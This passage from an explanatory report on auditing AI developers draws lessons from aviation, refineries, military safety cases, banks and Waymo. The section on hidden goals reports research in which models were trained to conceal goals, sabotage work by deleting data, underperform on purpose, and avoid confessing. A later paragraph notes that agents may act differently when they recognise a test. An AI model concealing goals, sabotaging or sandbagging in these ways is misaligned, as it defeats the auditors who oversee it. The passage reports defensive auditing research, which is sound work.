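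Each question needs a date and a rule for settling it, as in forecasting tournaments. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament in which people could answer up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month on average.

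An auditor who predicts override rates well may still be poor at predicting rare disasters. But a record of overconfidence on easy questions is a good reason to discount the same person's confidence on hard ones.

### Planted faults

Organizers can get answers even sooner by planting faults themselves. The best-known results come from medical journals. Schroter and colleagues (2008) removed the authors' names from three published reports of randomized trials and inserted nine major errors into each. Of the 607 *BMJ* reviewers who took part, between 418 and 522 read each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper.

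The reviewers noticed about 30% of the faults. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, so asking for a complete list might have produced a higher rate. Still, reviewers often miss more than people assume. If they notice 30% of faults instead of the 60% assumed in the earlier sample-size example, the auditor has to examine about 150 artifacts instead of 76.

Training has not reliably raised this rate. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials of workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring and feedback, with 616 journal reviewers. It found no effect on review quality, though the trials' results were inconsistent and the combined estimate was imprecise. In the *BMJ*'s trial, reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors, but *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*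 notes that the improvement did not last.

An AI audit could use the same method. Suppose the organizers plant 20 faults in copies of a developer's records, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 6 real ones. They found 60% of the planted faults, so there are probably about 10 real faults in total (6 / 0.6), four of them still undiscovered. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between 7 and 17.

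The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. A crude fault, such as a column of impossible ages, makes reviewers look better than they are. Organizers also need to include artifacts without faults and count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything will find every planted fault.

### Searching AI models for hidden goals

AI developers can plant a fault in the system itself by training a model to misbehave, then ask auditors to find out how it misbehaves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, and human research teams tried to uncover the goal.

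An exercise in which people search for a model's hidden goal is hard to repeat. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, people who have learned the answer can't take part again, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful sample. Anthropic therefore had AI agents search for the same hidden goal. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents relied heavily on tools for searching the model's training data and examining its internal workings, which an outsider with only a chat window would not have. However, the researchers had used this exercise while developing the agents, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

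*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger collection of 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users or secretly favoring a particular country, and trained not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so newer agents would probably do better.

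| Tools | Investigations that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

More access did not always improve the agent's results. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own, but the agent used them too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a theory. An audit team that adopts a new tool should therefore test whether it helps reviewers find more planted faults.

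Detection also depended heavily on the fault. With ordinary chat, the agent found a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. How the researchers had planted the behavior also mattered. The best tool succeeded in 87% of investigations when they had trained the model on documents describing its behavior and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. With example conversations and the stronger method, the tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. A detection rate from easy planted faults could therefore give an auditor false confidence about a model whose faults are well hidden.

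The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. There was something to find in every model, so the benchmark did not measure false alarms. A smaller exercise at Anthropic did include models with nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, and added two without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits and did not know which models were the saboteurs, then had two hours to identify them.

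Bowman classified all five models correctly. The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs, and their average scores looked no worse than the innocent models'. Bowman found the evidence by opening the conversations with the most worrying scores.

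Bowman's stated probabilities are more informative than his verdicts. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one, for a nearly perfect Brier score of at most 0.002 each. For the innocent models he said only that the chance was below 50%, so his score on each could have been as high as 0.5. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest to detect models that underperform on purpose. To win outright, the auditors must give every guilty model at least a 90% chance of being guilty and every innocent one at most 50%.

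Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. Bowman also knew that the game included saboteurs. The same evidence would be easier to dismiss in an ordinary audit, where saboteurs may be rare.

### Outcome bias

Knowing an outcome can distort a reviewer's judgment of the work that led to it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read two versions of the case, spaced well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

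The doctor knew the same facts in both versions, so the rating should have been the same. But the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points, even though the researchers had reminded the students to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

Because only 20 students took part, the size of the effect was uncertain. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, as a reviewer normally would.

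| Who decided | Study | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doctor | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect was larger in the new study, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. Most participants said outcomes should count, so they may not have seen their ratings as biased. But even those who said outcomes should not count gave ratings about 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

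Professionals show outcome bias too. *Using case vignettes*, a 2024 study, asked 191 emergency doctors and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases. In three of them, they rated the care lower when the patient did badly. The exception was a headache case designed to show excellent care. Clearly good work may be less vulnerable to outcome bias than work of middling quality, but one case is weak evidence for that.

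A related error, hindsight bias, distorts people's sense of how likely an outcome was. Baron and Hershey cite experiments by Fischhoff (1975) in which people who knew how an event had ended overestimated the probability that others would have given that ending beforehand. After a triage tool misses a stroke, a reviewer may think the danger was obvious and also judge the developer's decision more harshly than the odds justified.

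### Scoring the work before seeing the result

The simplest protection is to withhold the results until the reviewers have scored the process. Someone outside the panel removes incident reports and later performance data from the file. The reviewers record their scores, reasons and probabilities, and only then see what happened. They can add findings afterwards, but the original scores stay in the report.

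Removing the results isn't enough if the reviewers know that an incident prompted the audit, so the organizers can mix in files from similar projects that had no incidents. If the reviewers find the same test missing in both groups, its absence is a weaker explanation for the incidents than it would have seemed from the incident files alone.

Withholding results can deprive reviewers of legitimate evidence about the work. In Baron and Hershey's cases, the students had all the information the doctor had. Auditors rarely know as much as the team they are auditing, so a bad result is a reasonable sign that the team overlooked or concealed something. Baron and Hershey consider outcomes especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Results also help reviewers decide where to look in the data, for example when they know that a tool missed strokes among women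 over 80. After a serious incident, a hospital can't wait for a blind review before it switches the tool off.

A second stage recovers most of this information. Once the panel has recorded its blind scores, it can use the outcomes to search for faults it overlooked, marking those findings as hindsight. METR made a similar distinction when it rated Anthropic's reasoning and conclusion separately.

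### Holding people accountable for process or results

How carefully people think also depends on what they expect to be held accountable for. Under process accountability, they have to justify how they reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability they are evaluated only on its accuracy. Employers of auditors and regulators of AI developers have to choose between the two or combine them.

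Early experiments favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this work, including a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which people who had to justify their process gave probabilities that better matched how often they were right. Lerner and Tetlock reached a similar overall view in a 1999 review. One explanation is that a demand for results, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, causes stress without giving any guidance.

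Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know which methods the evaluator preferred, so they thought broadly to prepare for any criticism. Employees usually know what their evaluator prefers and can follow the accepted procedure, even a bad one. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. People under process accountability typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those under outcome accountability were only offered money for correct answers.

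The advantage also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), three experiments by de Langhe and colleagues, found that process accountability improved judgments when each clue could be weighed separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit. An auditor checking a list of required documents can weigh each item separately, but deciding whether a safety argument is coherent is closer to the kind of task where clues depend on each other.

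The longest experiment favored outcome accountability. In the forecasting tournament, Chang and colleagues trained 1,850 people in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to be judged in one of three ways. Some were judged only on accuracy, measured by Brier scores. Others were judged on process, with half of their score based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The rest received a hybrid score that weighted accuracy and process equally.

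| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Written reasons that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two answers, a score of 0.277 corresponds to assigning the right answer a probability of 63%, and 0.330 to assigning it 59%. The gap in scores widened over the ten months. For individual forecasters, the gap was about 0.02 and barely distinguishable from chance, though it also grew on later questions.

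People under process accountability wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts in response, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar for all three groups. Process accountability therefore helped other people learn, even though it did less for the forecasters' own accuracy.

Forecasters who said they followed the recommended practices were more accurate under all three rules, but the group with the strongest incentive to follow them did worst. Perhaps good forecasters follow these practices because they are already careful, and rewarding the practices produces more links and comments without more care. An AI developer could likewise respond to a documentation checklist by writing more documentation without taking more care.

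More frequent feedback could account for part of the difference. People under outcome accountability received accuracy scores about three times a month, while those under process accountability received process scores once a month and saw a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one version of each rule. In his 2017 thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, Chang found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on politically charged or highly unpredictable tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

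A mixed rule looks sensible for auditors. Other people have to act on an auditor's reasons, so the reasons need to be clear, and the hybrid group wrote almost as persuasively as the process group while losing little accuracy. The right mix depends on how soon auditors learn whether they were right. Someone who reads agent transcripts can get results from planted faults every week, so an employer can judge them mostly on accuracy. Someone who reviews a safety case about a rare catastrophe may never get a result, so the employer has to rely mainly on other experts' opinions of the reasoning.

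## Audit designs in safety-critical industries

Airlines, refineries, air forces and banks began auditing work with rare but severe failures long before AI developers did. They combine process and outcome evidence in different ways. Two of their audit systems failed so badly that public inquiries examined why.

### Observers on ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, a trained observer, usually a pilot, sits in the spare cockpit seat of a regular flight and records how the crew handles it. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that LOSA focuses on how crews manage errors, bad weather and faulty equipment because crews face these problems every day. AIN (2018) reports that the company one of the developers founded had helped more than 80 operators run nearly 150 audits, with 25,000 observations.

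FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes what observers record:

- **Threats** come from outside the crew, such as a thunderstorm or a dispatcher's mistake.
- **Errors** are the crew's own, such as a missed checklist item.
- **Undesired aircraft states** are situations in which the crew's actions have clearly reduced the safety margin. One example is an unstable approach, in which the aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or badly lined up.

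For each error, the observer also notes whether anyone caught it and what happened next. Airlines' two other sources of safety data, flight recorders that flag unusual maneuvers and pilots' voluntary reports of problems, both depend on something having gone wrong. By design, LOSA observers record every flight they join, including the majority that end well, so the airline also learns how crews recover from errors that nobody would have reported.

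Most observers are active pilots from the same airline, and typically 10% to 20% come from outside. They train for two or three days, practicing on scripted scenarios or videos, then observe one or two trial flights and discuss them with a trainer. The coordinator can drop anyone whose work isn't good enough. Observers describe events and don't grade the crew. Each writes a detailed account of the flight, which an analyst uses to check the observer's codes. A group of three or four airline and union representatives then compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded an omitted callout as an error but no manual requires that callout, the group deletes the error.

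These steps reduce the kind of disagreement seen among doctors who rated patients' records from general impressions. They also help an airline tell whether a problem lies with a crew or with a procedure. If 5% of crews miss a callout, the FAA suggests looking at those crews, but if half miss it, the procedure is probably at fault.

The audit depends on pilots behaving normally, so the airline promises not to punish anyone for what an observer sees. Observers write down no names, dates or flight numbers. Crews can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and management should not begin an audit without the support of the pilots' representatives. Without these protections, pilots may give an "angel" performance, according to the guidance. The FAA's *General Questions* adds that employees may behave differently at first but soon return to their usual habits if the observer is a colleague.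 Because participation is voluntary, the audit may miss the crews with the most to hide. The guidance treats a high refusal rate as a sign that pilots don't trust the program.

There is less evidence about whether LOSA makes flying safer. In the guidance's example, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16% of observed flights, changes its procedures, finds 12% three years later, and concludes that the changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, a drop of that size could easily be chance. By the formula used earlier for hospital deaths, the airline would need to observe about 1,200 flights in each audit to detect such a drop reliably. The recommended minimum of 50 flights per type of aircraft is enough to find common problems but not to measure them precisely. If 8 of 50 flights had an unstable approach, the true rate could be from 7% to 29%.

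Airlines can get feedback sooner by tracking unstable approaches between audits with flight recorders, which cover far more flights than the audits do. Measuring the audits' effect on accidents is much harder, because airline accidents are very rare and airlines that volunteer for audits may already be safer than others.

### Texas City and the wrong safety record

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

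The refinery's injury rate, the most familiar measure of safety, was the lowest in its history in 2004, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report. Such a rate consists mostly of falls, cuts and strained backs, which are common enough to count but have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. It also gives a death no more weight than a broken finger, and three people died in accidents at the refinery that year.

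The Board counted eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack in earlier years and found that most startups had involved high liquid levels in the tower. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, consultants gave managers a survey that described workers' fear of a catastrophe. The managers therefore had better evidence of the danger, from both outcomes and processes, but they watched and rewarded the injury rate instead.

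At the Board's urging, BP paid for an independent review of its five US refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel, which included safety engineers, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy and a union official. The members had expertise from several industries and did not train together on a common scale. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce, and sent technical consultants to inspect each refinery.

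The Baker Panel's report, published in January 2007, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It also criticized BP's process audits, in which auditors mainly checked whether legally required management systems existed and paid too little attention to whether they worked. BP relied heavily on internal auditors, some without the right qualifications, and senior managers reviewed few of their findings.

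In 2006 the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a method for choosing better measures in its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254). A company lists the systems that prevent its worst accidents and gives each one two kinds of indicator. A leading indicator measures whether the system is working before an accident happens, and a lagging indicator counts the times it has failed. The guide calls this "dual assurance". The table applies it to an overfilled tower and to the hospital triage tool.

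| Safeguard | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Level alarms on a tower | Share of alarms that work when tested on schedule | Number of times liquid rises above the safe level |
| Nurses' checks on the triage tool | Share of planted mistakes that nurses correct | Number of stroke patients who wait too long because nobody corrected the tool |

The company can also check the two indicators against each other. If every alarm passes its test but the tower keeps overfilling, the test is poor or the company has chosen the wrong safeguard. A company with no overfills has been lucky if a third of its alarms fail their tests.

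In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that arranges safety indicators in four tiers, from major leaks at the top to everyday matters such as overdue maintenance at the bottom. Near misses in the middle tiers are common enough to analyze, but an auditor must assume that they share causes with disasters.

The effect of these reforms is unclear. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million, largely because the company had not made repairs at Texas City that it had agreed to after the explosion. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was under contract to BP, exploded and killed 11 people. Executives were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

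### The Nimrod safety case

BP had tracked the wrong metric. The British military had a document meant to examine the right hazards, but the people responsible for it did the work badly.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. Escaping fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct close to the fuel system. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

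*The Nimrod Review*, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, and called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Each of its main criticisms suggests something a document reviewer can do.

| What went wrong | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. | Begin by trying to show that the system is unsafe. |
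| BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. | Count the unresolved hazards before reading the conclusion. |
| The analysis treated fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet had dozens every year. | Compare the most important estimates with service records. |
| QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly checking the reports. | State in the audit report what each reviewer read and tested. |
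| The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had little say. | Interview them, and look at the aircraft. |

Thirty years of flying was weak evidence that such a rare fire could not happen, especially since the Air Force had added midair refueling during that time. More relevant outcome evidence came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod and damaged nearby parts. The people responsible for the fleet did not reopen the safety case in response. An auditor of an AI system should ask which incidents would make the developer revise its safety argument, and whether any have already happened.

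Haddon-Cave also criticized audits that check only whether a company followed its procedure for writing a safety case. Such an audit could have passed the Nimrod safety case, which had the expected hazard lists, meetings and signatures. He wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know the equipment, instead of long documents that companies commission from outsiders and file away. Few people will read thousands of pages closely enough to find a wrong assumption.

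The Ministry of Defence created a separate regulator for military aviation in 2010. This gave someone outside the project teams the power to reject their arguments. However, serious military accidents are too rare and varied for a simple before-and-after comparison to show how much the reform helped.

### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews each medical device, and a significant change can require another review. Software developers release changes much more often than scanner manufacturers do, so the FDA tested whether it could appraise a medical software company once and then review its products more lightly.

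In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose nine companies for its Software Precertification pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. Its staff visited the companies and developed an appraisal based on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. Under the proposed system, a company that did well in the appraisal could release some low-risk products without prior review and get a faster review for others. In return, it would collect data on how its products performed in use. In Donabedian's terms, the FDA would have relied more on structure and process before release and more on outcomes afterwards.

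The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA's final report concluded that the agency could not adopt the approach under existing law, which requires it to assess the safety and effectiveness of individual devices. The agency said it would need new legislation from Congress. Even during the pilot, the FDA had to fit its tests into an existing route for new kinds of device, and few suitable products came through it.

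Pre-Cert therefore ended without showing whether companies with better appraisals make safer software. To find out, the FDA would have needed comparable results from the products of many companies, including some with poor appraisals, but it had only nine volunteers, most of them large or well known.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A developer can describe planned changes to a device, including how it will test them, and the FDA can approve the plan along with the device. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. This partly addresses the problem of frequent updates while keeping the review focused on a specific device.

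### Model validation in banks

American banks have had formal guidance on checking their models since 2011, and it explicitly joins process evidence to outcomes. The models estimate such things as how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. The banking regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026. Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation:

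- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, data and tests during development.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's output with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, and 3% do. If defaults were independent, chance would almost never produce 100 extra defaults, so the outcomes analysis reveals a problem. Experts reviewing the model's conceptual soundness may find the cause, for example that the developers used data only from years of economic growth. They could have raised this concern before the bank made any of the loans.

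The people who validate a bank's models have to provide what the guidance calls "effective challenge". They need the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Internal auditors then assess whether the validation is rigorous, generally without repeating it. The guidance prescribes no training course or test of agreement between reviewers, but it notes that when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment.

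Banks also have to validate models they buy. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and compare its results with real outcomes. A hospital that buys a triage tool is in much the same position.

This system failed at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when an investment office adopted a new model of its possible trading losses that roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that reviewers had approved the model without comparing it enough with past results. Staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made losses look less likely than they were. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. The 2011 guidance was already in force, so prescribing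 the right steps did not ensure that people did them well, though one case cannot show how many other failures validation has prevented.

The 2026 revision is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Its most important limit for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers simpler AI models, such as one that scores loan applications. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

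In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners. It bases the strictness of controls on the harm an agent could do, regardless of its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

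The OCC's AI supervisory framework includes testing, record-keeping and independent challenge. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that it creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners therefore have a list of questions to ask about AI agents, but the guidance on how banks should validate their models still does not cover these agents.

### Waymo's safety case and crash record

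Waymo's driverless cars now provide the largest public set of outcome data on an AI system that can kill people. Waymo says it uses its safety framework to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, and that its safety case explains and supports this process. Crash data collected after release provide a test of whether the process was sound.

Waymo has also hired outside auditors. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, has examined parts of its safety program, including how remote staff assist the cars. Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the complete case, so outsiders can't repeat a review of the whole argument.

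Reviewers can check much of Waymo's crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crash rate, which includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
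| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious ones instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85%. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes earlier, when the total was 170 million miles.

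The comparison depends on several adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, checked the result with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They started with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving driverless or supervised automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and further exclusions, such as crashes on private property, left 736. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of them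 had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They considered only 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable.

On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure. The two analyses are not fully independent, since both use Waymo's mileage and its crash reports to the government.

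The results for individual cities agree less well. ConsumerAffairs reports that the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and types of crash, and they use different human drivers for comparison. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work and crashes are more common. Waymo's comparison is probably fairer on this point, but the choice of comparison affects the result.

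Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless cars also often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right benchmark for whether Waymo's cars make today's roads safer, but not for whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

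Waymo's effect on deaths remains uncertain. Its total mileage is almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need to drive to demonstrate its safety, but Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

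So far, the crash data support the safety case's claim that Waymo's cars are safe enough for city streets, but they support it less well for rare situations. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Nobody was hurt, so the injury rate doesn't include these cases, but a safety case should cover the danger to children crossing in front of stopped buses. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, has argued that combined safety figures can make such unusual cases seem less important.

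Waymo could test its safety case more rigorously by publishing a prediction with each release, such as at most 0.8 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, and comparing it with the result. The public can see that the cars crash less than people do but can't tell whether Waymo's process predicted the rate accurately. That matters when the company expands to a new city or to freeways, where it has to rely on the process until it has data.

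Monitoring may also get harder. Teoh and colleagues think their method of reading every crash description will be unsustainable as fleets grow. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

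### What would transfer to AI

How well these designs would work for other AI systems depends largely on four conditions.

| Design | Stable technology | Known causal links | Access for auditors | Protection for people who report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSA | Yes, aircraft and procedures change slowly | Fairly strong, from accident investigations | By consent of the airline and crew | Strong |
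| Refinery indicators | Yes | Strong, based on physics and chemistry | Regulators can inspect | Poor at Texas City, where the panel found little trust |
| Military safety case | Mostly, but with later modifications | Strong | The ministry controlled the aircraft, but its adviser did not check the reports properly | Not part of the safety case itself |
| Pre-Cert | No | Untested | Voluntary | Not a main feature |
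| Bank model validation | Mostly, since it excludes the newest AI | Testable, because loans soon succeed or fail | Strong | Depends on reviewers' standing in the bank |
| Waymo | No, the software changes often | Testable for common crashes | Companies must report crashes, but not mileage | The cars' sensors record crashes |

LOSA's three-year cycle suits a stable technology such as airliners, which stay in service for decades. An AI developer may replace a model several times within three years. Waymo's software changes too, but its task stays the same and the fleet drives millions of miles a week, so results accumulate quickly. An agent that processes thousands of insurance claims a day could be monitored similarly. For a general-purpose model that people use for new tasks every month, old results are a weaker guide to future performance.

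Engineers know why fuel burns when it touches a hot duct, so they can defend a rule that keeps the two apart even if no aircraft has yet caught fire. Bodkin and colleagues similarly point out that licensing nuclear operators and drug manufacturers certifies people's understanding of systems based on well-understood principles. Nobody can yet explain a large AI model's behavior from its code and parameters in the same way. An AI auditor can still use leading indicators, but should treat each one as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts failures, much as banks compare a model's predictions with actual defaults.

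Bank examiners have the strongest legal right of access to records. A bank cannot simply refuse to share even very sensitive ones, such as those on security weaknesses, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. Examiners may agree to read such records at the bank or see a redacted version, and either arrangement would also suit AI developers worried about leaks. Access isn't enough without the legal authority to act on it. In Pre-Cert, the companies cooperated, but the FDA had no power to base its decisions on what it learned.

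LOSA's rules for protecting the people being observed are probably the easiest part to copy. An AI company could let reviewers from other teams observe ordinary work, leave names out of the findings, and promise not to use them in performance reviews. It would still need a separate way to deal with serious misconduct.

AI agents need an adapted form of this protection, because a model may learn to leave out what its developers penalize, as in Google's accidental training run, or give an "angel" performance when it recognizes a test. Auditors would have a better chance of seeing how an agent normally works if they sampled transcripts from ordinary use and the findings were kept out of training.

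## Audit designs for AI developers and deployers

Auditors of AI developers usually have to negotiate for access to records, whereas bank examiners can demand them by law. The resulting contract determines what the auditors may read, whom they may question and what the public will learn. During 2026, several developers gave outsiders much more access than before, on terms that varied by contract.

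### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in such a finding. The scale is for "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

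| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and its written reasoning. A few internal documents and the company's own statements. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. Glaring gaps in the documents. | Abilities that take skill to draw out. Practice that differs from the documents. Any concealment. |
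| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, past incidents, and staff in several departments. | Sloppy work, broken policies and selective reporting of tests, in the areas examined. | Problems elsewhere, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud. |
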